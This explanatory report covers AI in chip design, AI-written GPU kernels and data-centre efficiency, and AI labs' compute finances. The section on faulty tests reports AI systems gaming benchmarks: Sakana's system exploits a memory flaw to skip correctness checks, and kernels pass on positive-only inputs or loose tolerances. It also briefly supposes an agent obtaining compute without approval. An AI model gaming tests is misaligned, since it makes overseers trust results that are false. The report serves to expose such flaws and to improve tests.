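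Mistakes are harder to fix the later someone finds them. Before layout, fixing one means editing some code and repeating the tests. After layout, the same edit can force engineers to redo the placement and wiring, and may introduce new faults. After tape-out, a fix also requires new masks and months of waiting. Agents can greatly reduce the work of changing a design that has already been laid out. When Verkor changed the speed target for VerTQ after the first version was complete, the agent restructured large parts of the design by itself. But an agent can't make masks cheaper or factories faster, so its checks before tape-out have to be as thorough as a human team's.

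### Verkor's processor and what came after it

Verkor gave its agent a 219-word specification for a simple processor that follows RISC-V, a public standard for processor instructions. The specification set the number of pipeline stages, the connections to memory, a target speed of 1.6 gigahertz and a maximum average of 1.5 clock cycles per instruction. Verkor also supplied manuals, the Spike simulator and free layout software. After 12 hours, the agent had produced complete layouts of several versions. The fastest, called VerCore, reached 1.48 gigahertz in the timing reports, and Verkor compares its performance to that of an Intel Celeron from 2011.

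Without its fast memory, VerCore covers only 0.0028 square millimetres, so about 300,000 copies would fit on the largest chip that a factory can print in one exposure. Verkor has not reported manufacturing VerCore. According to TechSpot's *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* (2026), the layout used an academic design kit that models a 7-nanometre process. The kit is good enough to estimate speed and area, but it does not describe any real factory's process.

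The document was short, but it took an expert to write. Without the limit on clock ticks per instruction, the agent sometimes produced a much slower processor. Verkor concluded that experienced architects would still have to guide such systems. It expects teams that work this way to finish even the most complex designs in three to six months instead of 18 to 36, though it has not yet shown this on a commercial chip.

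Some people in the industry objected that the models had probably seen free RISC-V designs during training. Verkor dismissed the objection, but its later work is stronger evidence against it. In March 2026 Google announced TurboQuant, a way to compress the working memory a language model uses while generating text. Verkor knew of no hardware for it, and gave its agent the papers, an existing software version and about a page of instructions. In 80 hours the agent chose an architecture and designed VerTQ, a circuit with 5,129 arithmetic units.

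VerTQ's layout is for a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip with logic that engineers can rewire by loading a new file. The agent tested the design with data from a small language model, but only on texts of 64 tokens, because Verkor had too few servers for longer simulations. Verkor wanted to test texts of about 32,000 tokens, and the shorter tests could have missed a fault that appears only in long texts. Verkor also chose VerTQ as one of four designs to publish from a larger set of trials, so it shows what the agent can do at its best but not how often it succeeds.

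At least one agent-built design has gone to a factory. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person, working evenings and weekends with AI agents, designed a small circuit and submitted it for manufacture within five weeks. It went on a shuttle, a production run in which many designers share the cost of one set of masks. Sharing the cost removes much of the financial risk of a mistake, but each designer gets only a small area of silicon.

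### Redwood

In August 2026 the startup Architect Labs announced Redwood, an accelerator for running AI models in robots, drones and other devices with limited power. Two human architects wrote the specification. The company says its AI system then produced everything else in under two weeks, including the logic, the tests, the formal proofs and the software that runs on the chip. When the architects change the specification, the system can usually produce and check a new version within 48 hours. Checks of the whole chip can take longer because commercial design tools are slow.

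Architect Labs reports that its tests reached more than 95 percent coverage on every part of the chip. Coverage is the share of the design's code, and of a list of planned situations, that the tests have exercised. High coverage doesn't prove that the design is correct, because a test can run a line of code without detecting that the result is wrong. The same AI system also wrote the design and the tests, so if it misunderstood the specification, it could have made the same mistake in both.

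Running the design on real hardware is a more independent check. On an FPGA, Redwood operates at 250 megahertz and can run open AI models such as Llama and Qwen. Engineers know what these models should output, so they can tell whether the logic works. Architect Labs says the first version it moved from simulation to the FPGA had no bugs.

An FPGA cannot show how fast a manufactured Redwood would be or how much power it would use, so Architect Labs estimated both from its FPGA measurements, according to Buntz (2026) in *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano*. The company projects that Redwood, made on Samsung's 8-nanometre process, would produce 1.75 times as much output as Nvidia's small Jetson Orin Nano computer and use about 47 percent less power. But Nvidia plans to release a successor in the first half of 2027 with twice the performance of the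 best current version, so Redwood may face a much stronger competitor by the time it goes on sale.

Architect Labs has not yet sent its Redwood design to be manufactured. It plans to have TSMC make the chip but has set no date because its AI system is still improving the design, according to 凤凰网's *20岁辍学生用AI两周造芯，性能超英伟达Orin，获1.6亿融资* (2026). The published projections are for a Samsung process, so the TSMC version would need new ones. Matthew Guthaus, a professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz, warns in the article that AI can make silly mistakes in chip design and needs close supervision. Ebrahim Hussain, the company's chief executive, replies that the system checks its own work.

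*Redwood* (2026), the company's paper, adds that a Qwen model running on the FPGA helped design the next version, and calls this an early step towards AI that improves its own hardware.

The measured efficiency of a newer processor architecture, Frostbite, depended on the choice of test programs. A startup announced in November 2026 that AI agents had invented it. People chose 25 test programs and let the agents use ten of them to tune the design, according to TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026). Downing's *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (2026) reports that Frostbite did 4.59 times as much work per watt as a simple conventional processor, but 3.83 times as much on the other 15 programs. If the first figure is an average over all 25, the gain on the ten tuning programs was about sixfold. The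 lower figure is the better guide to new programs. Both figures come from tests before manufacture, and the processor used for comparison carries out instructions strictly in order, unlike faster processors.

### OpenAI's Jalapeño

Jalapeño is the most important industrial case because it is a full-size AI accelerator and working samples exist. OpenAI designed it for inference, Broadcom turned the design into a manufacturable chip and supplied networking technology, and Celestica worked on the boards and racks (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI says its own models sped up "parts of the design and optimization process".

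OpenAI says the chip took nine months from initial design to tape-out, which it believes is a record for an advanced high-performance chip of this kind. In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count about 16 months, starting when OpenAI began hiring the team. The table combines the two accounts.

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI begins hiring; SemiAnalysis starts its count |
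| About February 2025 | OpenAI starts its nine-month count |
| November 2025 | Tape-out |
| About May 2026 | Engineers begin testing manufactured samples |
| August 2026 | A factory is making a revised version |
| End of 2026 | Planned first use in data centres |
| 2027 | Planned increase in production, with most chips due late in the year |

Whether this was unusually fast depends on whether we count nine months or 16. Reuters' *Architect Labs raises $24 million to take on Broadcom, Marvell* (2026) gives roughly two years as the usual time to design a custom chip. Nine months is less than half of that, and 16 months is about a third less. The 16-month count may overstate the design work because it includes months of hiring that a company with an experienced chip team would not need. But nine months may leave out some of the work, since engineers who join early usually start thinking about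 the architecture. Design also continued after tape-out, and the revised version does about 25 percent more work per watt than the first.

In tests that Shan and colleagues watched in OpenAI's laboratory, the Jalapeño chip produced more text per unit of power than any Nvidia, AMD or Google chip they had been able to test. It also beat the best published results for Nvidia's new Rubin. But OpenAI supplied the numbers, and the tests used fairly short prompts, which are easier to handle than the long texts agents work with.

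### How much of Jalapeño did AI contribute?

OpenAI credits AI with reducing the area of the chip's vector units by 8 percent and of its matrix engine, which does most of the arithmetic, by 10 percent. The redesigned blocks also used less power and had better timing, though Shan and colleagues note that OpenAI did not give the exact conditions of the comparison.

These blocks fill only part of the chip. If they filled half of it (an assumed share), the saving would be 4 to 5 percent of the chip's area. Designers can use that space for more arithmetic units or memory, but the saving accounts for little of Jalapeño's lead over older chips. Shan and colleagues attribute much of the chip's performance to its simple memory system, which moves less data, and to designing the hardware and software together.

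AI's effect on the timetable is harder to measure. Shan and colleagues take the short schedule as evidence that AI speeds up chip design, but they also credit heavy spending, practical decisions and an exceptional team. OpenAI also had no earlier chip to stay compatible with, and it could rely on Broadcom, which already helps large cloud companies make their own chips. All of these factors would have saved time even without AI.

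Comparing OpenAI with other companies doesn't show how much of its speed came from AI either. Shan and colleagues say that Meta and Microsoft have worked on their own accelerators for much longer without success. Both companies have plenty of money, so money alone can't explain OpenAI's speed. They also have access to capable AI models, which suggests that OpenAI's team and its decisions mattered a great deal. To measure AI's contribution, a company would have to compare the hours spent on similar design tasks with and without AI.

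Agents may also be able to do more now than they could when OpenAI designed Jalapeño. OpenAI taped it out in November 2025, about a month before Verkor's first processor. Verkor says the agent that designed that processor was good at implementation but poor at architecture, and that it has largely fixed this by redesigning the agent and using models released in April 2026. A company starting a chip today could use much better agents from the beginning.

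### A low score on a harder test

In October 2026 Nvidia and ChipAgents, a startup that helps companies automate chip design, released a benchmark of how well AI models design chips. According to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*, the best agent used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and scored 16.6 percent. Fable 5.1 was one of the strongest models available at the time.

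This score is compatible with the successes of Verkor and Architect Labs. A company showing off its agent can choose the task, improve the instructions and publish only the designs that worked, while a benchmark has tasks fixed beforehand and includes the failures. The score shows that a leading model still fails at most of the design problems that two companies in the field consider a worthwhile test. It doesn't mean that AI can do about a sixth of a chip engineer's job, since an easier set of tasks would have given a higher figure. ChipAgents' chief executive, William Wang, says the company made this benchmark especially difficult.

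Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, also described large gains from AI on narrow tasks in a March 2026 talk, reported in *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*. Whenever Nvidia moves to a new manufacturing process, it has to redesign 2,500 to 3,000 standard cells. This used to take eight engineers about ten months, but the NVCell program now does it overnight on one GPU.

That saves 80 months of an engineer's work. If a new GPU takes 300 engineers two years (an assumed figure, in line with Verkor's "hundreds"), that is about 1 percent of the total work. Many such tools could together save a lot of work, but each speeds up only its own step. Verification is the longest stage at Nvidia, and Dally's researchers are still trying to shorten it.

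Nvidia also has two language models for its engineers, ChipNeMo and BugNeMo. It made them by further training the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2 on internal documents, including the code for every GPU it has produced. They answer engineers' questions, write short pieces of code and summarise bug reports. In 2023 Nvidia found that they matched or beat a general model five times their size on a range of chip design tasks. This shows that a chip company's private records can be very useful for training, although general models have improved a lot since then. Dally said that designing a whole GPU from a prompt was still a distant goal.

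The big sellers of chip-design software are also adopting language models. Synopsys has announced Synopsys Autopilot and GPT-Synopsys, a specialised model developed with OpenAI, while Cadence has announced Maestro. These companies have an advantage because agents still need conventional tools to simulate a circuit, lay it out and check it. Architect Labs, for example, used commercial tools to verify Redwood. But Verkor expects agents to make it easier for customers to switch suppliers, because engineers will no longer have to learn each tool.

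### What people still decide

In all of these projects, people decided what the chip was for and how to judge it, whether by a speed target, a power limit or a list of test programs. These choices matter more as agents get better at meeting the targets they are given. Verkor's agent sometimes set itself unrealistic goals, such as too high a clock speed, when its instructions allowed it.

People often supply the main ideas too. *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026) describes a project in which a person proposed the major changes to a processor, such as having it carry out several instructions at once. One AI model divided the work into tasks with conditions for success, and others wrote the code and tested it. The records list 115 simulations by these worker agents, 40 layouts for an FPGA and four runs on a physical board. The person approved the work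 and decided when to stop.

Human approval can become the slowest step. Verkor calls human review the major bottleneck for its agents, and the only remedy it has found is for designers to think through the main limits on power, speed and area before the work starts. For a large chip, someone also has to decide when the checks are good enough to justify spending tens of millions of dollars on masks. An agent can supply test results and proofs to support that decision, but if they are wrong, the company that pays for the masks bears the loss.

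## How much computing power does AI recover from existing chips?

In the best-documented case, AI recovered about 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing capacity through better scheduling, and cut the training time of Gemini models by 1 percent through a faster kernel. AI can speed up a single kernel by far more than 1 percent, but each kernel does only part of a chip's work. Gains are largest on new chips and lightly tuned software, and they shrink as software approaches the hardware's limit.

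### Why chips run below their peak speed

A chip's arithmetic units often wait for data from memory, as with Kimi K2.6, and they also lose time to fixed delays. The chip takes a moment to launch each kernel, and units that finish early wait for the rest before the next step begins. Shan and colleagues note that such delays limit GPUs most when few users are being served, because there is little work to spread the delays over.

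Chips waste more time on matrices whose sizes don't fit the hardware evenly. Suppose a matrix unit processes 128 columns at once. A matrix with 130 columns then needs two passes, and the second uses only 2 of the unit's 128 columns.

Programmers have two main ways to reduce these losses. Tiling splits a large matrix multiplication into blocks that fit in the chip's small, fast memory. With square tiles *b* numbers wide, multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices requires fetching about 2*n*<sup>3</sup>/*b* numbers from main memory, so doubling the tile width halves the traffic, as long as the tiles still fit. Fusion combines several operations into one kernel, which reduces the number of kernel launches and keeps intermediate results on the chip.

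A data centre can also waste processors when a machine runs out of memory, because the machine can't accept another job even if many of its processors are free. Engineers call these processors "stranded", and a better schedule leaves fewer of them.

### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that improves programs by trial and selection. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the process:

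1. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a test that gives any version a score.
2. AlphaEvolve picks some earlier versions from its database and puts them in a prompt, together with their scores.
3. Google's Gemini models propose edits to the code. A small, fast model supplies many ideas, and a larger one supplies fewer but better ones.
4. AlphaEvolve runs each new version, starting with cheap tests so that it can drop bad ideas early.
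5. It stores the new version and its score. High-scoring versions become the starting points for later edits, along with some that differ from them, so that the search doesn't settle on one idea too soon.

A search takes thousands of proposals, and AlphaEvolve can use around 100 hours of computing to test one of them. The method works only where a computer can score the proposals. It is well suited to reducing running time, which a computer can measure directly.

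### What it achieved at Google

Google's scheduler, Borg, has to choose among the machines that could run each job. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for ranking them:

score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

Here *c* is the share of a machine's free processors that the job would take, and *m* is the share of its free memory. Borg assigns the job to the machine with the highest score. Suppose a job needs 4 processors and 16 gigabytes of memory. On a machine with 8 processors and 32 gigabytes free, both shares are 0.5 and the score is −3. On a machine with 5 processors and 160 gigabytes free, the shares are 0.8 and 0.1 and the score is about −9. Borg would choose the first machine, which would still have room for another identical job. The second would have had 144 gigabytes of memory left but only one processor to use it.

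AlphaEvolve developed the formula in a simulator, and Google tested it on recent workloads not used in the search. After Google deployed it everywhere, measurements confirmed that it recovered an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the formula had been in use for more than a year. The figure covers Google's whole fleet, so it doesn't show how much capacity the company recovered on AI chips.

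AlphaEvolve searched for a rule that chooses tile sizes in an important matrix multiplication kernel used to train Gemini. It timed the candidates on real TPUs with half of the matrix shapes that Google's engineers use, and the team checked the winning rule on the other half. The kernel ran 23 percent faster on average than with the experts' rule, and Gemini's training time fell by 1 percent. The search took days, while engineers had needed months for such work.

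AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix unit. Google's designers checked the change and included it in an upcoming chip. But the software that later turns the code into logic gates found the same saving independently, so the finished chip would probably have had it anyway.

### How a large local gain becomes a small overall one

Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, use a standard formula known as Amdahl's law. If a kernel takes up a share *s* of the running time and becomes σ times as fast, the share of total time saved is

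*s* × (1 − 1/σ)

With a speedup of σ = 1.23, Google's kernel took about 19 percent less time to run. For this to cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent, the kernel must have taken up about 5 percent of that time. Reducing the kernel's running time to zero would therefore have cut training time by only about 5 percent.

A company that obtained both of Google's gains on the same machines could do about 1.7 percent more work. That would be worth about $17 billion on the nearly $1 trillion that companies are investing in AI chips and data centres in 2026. But the performance per dollar of AI chips improves by 1.7 percent in about two weeks.

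Agarwal and colleagues measured how much time different operations take in several models running on Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020. They treated matrix multiplication and attention (the operation that relates tokens to one another) as already near-optimal, because Nvidia's libraries and a kernel called FlashAttention run them efficiently.

| Workload | Time in near-optimal kernels | Time that better kernels could reduce | Realistic saving |
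|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, 70 billion parameters, in use | 85.9% | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| Language model, 14 billion parameters, in use | 79.8% | 16.8% | 2.5% |
| Same 14-billion model, in training | 64.4% | 16.1% | 2.4% |
| Recommendation model, in use | 37.4% | 58.2% | 8.6% |

The last column assumes that AI saves no time on problems where its kernels fail to beat the existing software. On 12 problems taken from recommendation models, AI-written kernels ran faster than the existing software on five, with a median speed-up of 1.55 times, which saves 35.5 percent of a kernel's time. Multiplying 58.2 percent by 5/12 and by 35.5 percent gives the 8.6 percent in the table. In the best case, a single kernel replaced eight table lookups and ran 6.9 times as fast.

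The estimates for language models may be too low. AlphaEvolve made a FlashAttention kernel 32 percent faster in one configuration that Google used for inference on GPUs, although Agarwal and colleagues would have counted attention as near-optimal. Newer chips also probably leave more room for improvement than the A100, because programmers have had years to tune software for the A100.

### How well models write kernels

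The usual benchmark is *KernelBench*, from the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab. In each of its 250 tasks, a model must replace code in PyTorch, a popular library for building neural networks, with a faster kernel. Agarwal and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on 56 of the simplest tasks, which involve one operation each, and it wrote correct kernels for 91 percent. On 22 of the tasks, its kernel was also faster than the existing software, with a median speed-up of 1.24 times. The best open model they tested was correct on only 30 percent.

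*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that KernelBench's standard procedure overstates how much models speed up code. It runs PyTorch without a widely used setting that sends matrix multiplication to the GPU's specialised matrix units, so a kernel can appear much faster than PyTorch just by using those units. With the setting switched on and stricter tests of correctness, the average speed of GPT-5.5's kernels fell from 1.43 times PyTorch's to 0.88 times. The table gives speeds relative to PyTorch for four of the seven models in the study.

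| Model | Single operations | Short sequences of operations | Whole networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.59 |

The kernels can still be useful even with an average below 1. GPT-5.5 beat PyTorch on about half of the problems, so an engineer could use its kernels for those and keep PyTorch for the rest. The models also couldn't time their code and revise it. Each model answered every problem five times, and the researchers kept the fastest correct answer.

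Agents that can test and revise their code do much better. In May 2026, a University of Washington team won one track of a kernel-writing contest with code written entirely by agents (Kamahori, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026*). On a harder benchmark, KernelBench-Mega, Claude Fable 5's code ran 18.7 times as fast as an optimised PyTorch version, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464*. Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 14.4 times and GPT-5.5 4.3 times. Fable 5 fused all the work for each token into one kernel, while the other leading entries launched between 4 and 14 kernels per token.

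Few of these results come from working systems. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (Shen, Huang and Dong, 2026) reports that most studies measure isolated operations, although Meta uses AI-written kernels in production.

### Speed-ups that came from faulty tests

In February 2025 the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced that its AI CUDA Engineer could make PyTorch operations 10 to 100 times as fast. Outsiders could not reproduce the gains, and one user measured a threefold slowdown (Kowatek, *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*). Sakana then admitted that its system had found a flaw in how the test program used memory, which in some cases let it skip the check for correct answers (*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025)). Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, said the corrected gain was closer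 to 10 to 100 percent (Techmeme, *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*).

Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes one way such a flaw can work. The test program first runs the original code, which leaves the right answer in memory. A kernel that does nothing may then receive the same piece of memory for its output, so the test program finds the right answer there.

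Better models still exploit weak tests. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 had produced an apparent 374-fold speed-up on ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. All the test inputs were positive, so the kernel returned them unchanged. Agarwal and colleagues found a 283-fold speed-up from a kernel that wrote only 0.3 percent of its output. The task was softmax, which turns a row of numbers into probabilities that add up to one. Each row had 393,216 numbers, so the correct probabilities were around 0.0000025. The test accepted errors of up to 0.01, so a row of zeros would have passed.

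The researchers investigated the second case only because the speed-up was physically impossible. Another softmax kernel, which a less extreme error made look 1.7 times as fast, was their best result for two days. False gains are therefore more dangerous when they are believable. Tests with hidden inputs and basic checks, such as whether the probabilities add up to one, would have caught the errors in both kernels.

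Google avoided much of this risk by limiting what AlphaEvolve could change. The scheduling formula only ranks machines that Borg has already identified as suitable, and the tiling rule changes how the kernel divides up a multiplication but not the calculation itself. A bad proposal could make either one slower but couldn't make its results incorrect.

### Codex and the Jalapeño chip

OpenAI relied on AI-written kernels for its inference chip, Jalapeño, from early on. Shan and colleagues report that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote kernels of up to about 3,000 lines in a low-level style, and that automatic checks tested them. Engineers guided the early work closely, but a more powerful internal version of Codex later needed much less help. When OpenAI prepared to run a DeepSeek model for a benchmark, it had no kernel for that model's type of attention, and Codex wrote one without any work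 from the company's kernel engineers.

According to OpenAI, the chip's throughput more than doubled in less than two weeks at some speeds of response for each user. Part of the gain may have come from other changes, since the team also went from running a model on 8 chips to 32 within eight days. Throughput also started low, because engineers had been testing the first samples for only about three months.

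This speed matters for chip design too. Jalapeño has to request data from memory in advance, and good timing is hard to work out by hand. Shan and colleagues think OpenAI could accept this difficulty because it expected Codex to do the tedious tuning. A company without such a tool might have chosen a slower chip that was easier to program.

### Do the gains repeat?

As software approaches the hardware's limit, each gain leaves less for the next. The results follow this pattern.

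| Software | State before AI worked on it | Gain in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Jalapeño's inference software | A few months old | More than 100%, at some settings |
| Gemini's matrix multiplication kernel | Tuned by experts | 23% |
| Large data-centre programs | Already optimised with advanced tools | 0.23% to 1.6% |

The last row comes from *AI-PROPELLER* (Ananda, Gupta and Grossman, 2026), which used AlphaEvolve to rearrange programs' instructions in memory. Agarwal and colleagues also asked a model to improve 11 kernels that already worked, and the overall gain after two rounds was zero.

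Some software already runs about as fast as the chip allows. After each training step, a chip must read and rewrite every parameter. For a model with 14.7 billion parameters, this moves 88 gigabytes of data, which should take an A100 about 59 milliseconds. Agarwal and colleagues measured 56 milliseconds. This update took 18 percent of the training time, and no kernel can shorten it much unless the training method moves less data.

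Plenty of software still hasn't been tuned so thoroughly. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and that the software firm Schrödinger made its molecular models about four times as fast. At Google, AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for what to keep in fast memory, a task that had previously taken people months. These are Google's own accounts of its successes, and they don't show how efficient the software was beforehand.

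New chips and new kinds of model also reopen the gap, because old kernels rarely suit them. Suppose a chip runs at half its eventual speed for the first six months of a four-year life while engineers tune its software. If AI cuts those six months to one, the chip does about 6 percent more work over its life. The next generation of chips could gain about 6 percent in the same way, but the two gains would not add up, because engineers have to tune each generation's software from the start.

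## How do AI systems bring in more computing resources?

AI systems bring in computing resources mainly by earning money that their developers spend on chips and data centres. Anthropic's quarterly compute bill, for example, had reached nearly $10 billion by the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. People also use AI to run data centres more efficiently, which adds perhaps 1 or 2 percent to their capacity. An AI agent could also obtain compute for itself without anyone's approval, but no public evidence shows an agent gaining a significant amount this way.

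### The revenue cycle

OpenAI calls its version of this cycle a flywheel. Better infrastructure lets the company train and serve better models, which become better products. These attract more customers, and the company reinvests the added revenue in infrastructure. Sarah Friar, the company's finance chief, summarized the cycle as "Revenue funds the next leap," according to Neowin's *OpenAI CFO defends spending*.

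Friar pointed out that OpenAI's revenue had tripled to $20 billion while its compute also grew. This fits the flywheel, but either kind of growth could have caused the other, because revenue pays for compute and a company short of chips has to turn customers away.

Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing give the clearest figures. The table combines them with estimates from Epoch AI and ratios from Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The compute figure for the third quarter of 2025 is calculated from the 382 percent yearly increase reported in MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026).

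| Period | Revenue | Compute spending | Compute spending per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (full year) | $41 million | $433 million | $10.56 |
| First quarter of 2025 | $376 million | $0.9 billion | $2.51 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $1.4 billion | about $2 billion | about $1.50 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $0.48 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | nearly $10 billion | about $0.58 |

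On an annual basis, compute spending grew about 90-fold between 2023 and the third quarter of 2026, while revenue grew more than 1,600-fold. In the latest quarter, however, compute spending grew faster than revenue, rising about 75 percent while revenue rose 47 percent.

### Who pays for the compute

Investors paid for nearly all of Anthropic's compute in 2023, when it cost more than ten times the company's revenue. By the first half of 2026, customers were paying for it. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used, and that capital spending was only $482 million.

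Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. The company had therefore used only about $10 billion of outside money, net, which is roughly one quarter's compute bill at the latest rate. Most of the money was recent, as financing brought in $110.8 billion in the first half of 2026. Even unspent, the money helps persuade suppliers that Anthropic can pay for capacity it orders years ahead.

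OpenAI depends far more on investors. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). It had a quarterly operating loss of $13.5 billion, against Anthropic's $567 million (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*). The company expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027 (The Information, 2026, *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year*). The 2026 figure equals 90% of its planned compute spending for that year.

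Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues are not quite comparable. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) explains that when a customer buys tokens through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, but OpenAI counts only its own share.

### How borrowing speeds up the cycle

A company can also obtain compute before it has earned the money to pay for it. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic secured more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems:

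1. Anthropic agreed to lease the systems for five years.
2. A company created for the deal arranged to borrow $34.5 billion from investors, to be repaid from Anthropic's lease payments.
3. That company buys the equipment in about 16 stages and leases it to Anthropic.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can claim the equipment. Broadcom, which helps make the TPUs, has also promised to cover most remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt.

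The largest part of the debt protected by Broadcom, $24 billion, pays 5.75 percent interest, while the $4.5 billion without that protection pays 8.5 percent. On $24 billion, the difference would be $660 million a year. That amount overstates the value of Broadcom's promise, because the unprotected lenders are also repaid last.

Investors lent another $15.2 billion to build five data centres for Anthropic, with Google covering part of the losses if the tenant stops paying rent. The two sums total nearly $50 billion. Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced the programme in November 2025, and lenders arranged much of the debt before its revenue surged in 2026, so they were lending against expected revenue. Investment in computing can therefore run well ahead of what AI has earned.

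### Where the cycle can break

Anthropic's spending commitments are much more certain than its income. At the end of September 2026, they totaled $895.4 billion, mostly for compute. MarketWatch reports that $69.8 billion is due within a year and a total of $447.5 billion before the end of 2030. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would earn about $68 billion a year, slightly less than the first year's payments. After that, the payments average about $116 billion a year until the end of 2030.

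Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many of Anthropic's customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. As of June, customers had signed contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future service. Tully adds that Anthropic cannot cancel 70 percent, by value, of a $630 billion group of compute contracts. If revenue stopped growing, the company would have to draw on its $146.6 billion in cash, investments and credit, or renegotiate.

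Better models may also fail to bring in more revenue, although until recently they reliably did. According to You and Bye, the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. But some of that growth came from customers adopting abilities that models already had, and that part will slow once most potential customers have adopted them. You and Bye think it matters whether each new level of ability starts its own wave of adoption.

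Competition can pass the benefit of a better model on to customers. Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue did not grow for two months, although its models were at or near the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Two months is too short to show a lasting change.

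Timing is another weak point. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it, according to *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026). Demand in the third quarter was higher than expected, so the company bought $5 billion of compute at short notice and at higher prices. That purchase was about half of its compute bill and the main reason it gave for its operating loss. Companies can book more capacity in advance to avoid paying a premium or turning customers away, but they then pay for idle chips if demand falls short.

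More spending by one company doesn't always add to the world's computing power. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, more than it had spent on compute in all of 2025. But Colossus 1 was already running, so renting it gave Anthropic computing power that xAI could no longer use.

When factories cannot keep up with demand, extra revenue can simply raise the price of compute, as seems to have happened in early 2026. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd put the rent of an H100 at around $2 an hour that spring. He argued that if AI could fully replace an office worker, the price could rise towards the worker's wage of about $50 an hour. Higher prices would encourage chipmakers to expand, but until they did, the same money would buy much less compute. The shortage may have eased since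 then. Around the start of December, The Information reported unsold servers and falling rental rates.

### AI in the running of data centres

The best measurements of AI in data-centre operation come from cooling. In 2016 DeepMind trained neural networks on years of sensor readings from Google's data centres, such as temperatures and pump speeds, to predict how changing the settings would affect energy use. Choosing settings this way cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40 percent, and the total overhead (all the power that does not reach the computers) by 15 percent. At first, people decided whether to follow the system's recommendations. In 2018 Google let the system control the cooling directly, within safety limits and while operators could still take over, and reported average savings of about 30 percent.

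Later reported savings were smaller. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) reported energy savings of 9 and 13 percent at two facilities. Meta reported in 2024 that reinforcement learning had cut the energy used by its cooling fans by 20 percent and water use by 4 percent. Savings depend on how well engineers had already tuned the cooling, and fans account for only part of a site's overhead.

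The saved electricity is worth more if it powers extra chips than if it lowers the bill. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to run. If its overhead is 10 percent of the power its chips use, close to what Google reports for its own sites, cutting that overhead by 15 percent would let the same grid connection supply about 1.4 percent more chips. At the original site's cost, that extra capacity is worth about $500 million. The gain is about twice the 0.7 percent of computing capacity that Google recovered through better scheduling. Removing the overhead entirely would make room for only 10 percent more chips.

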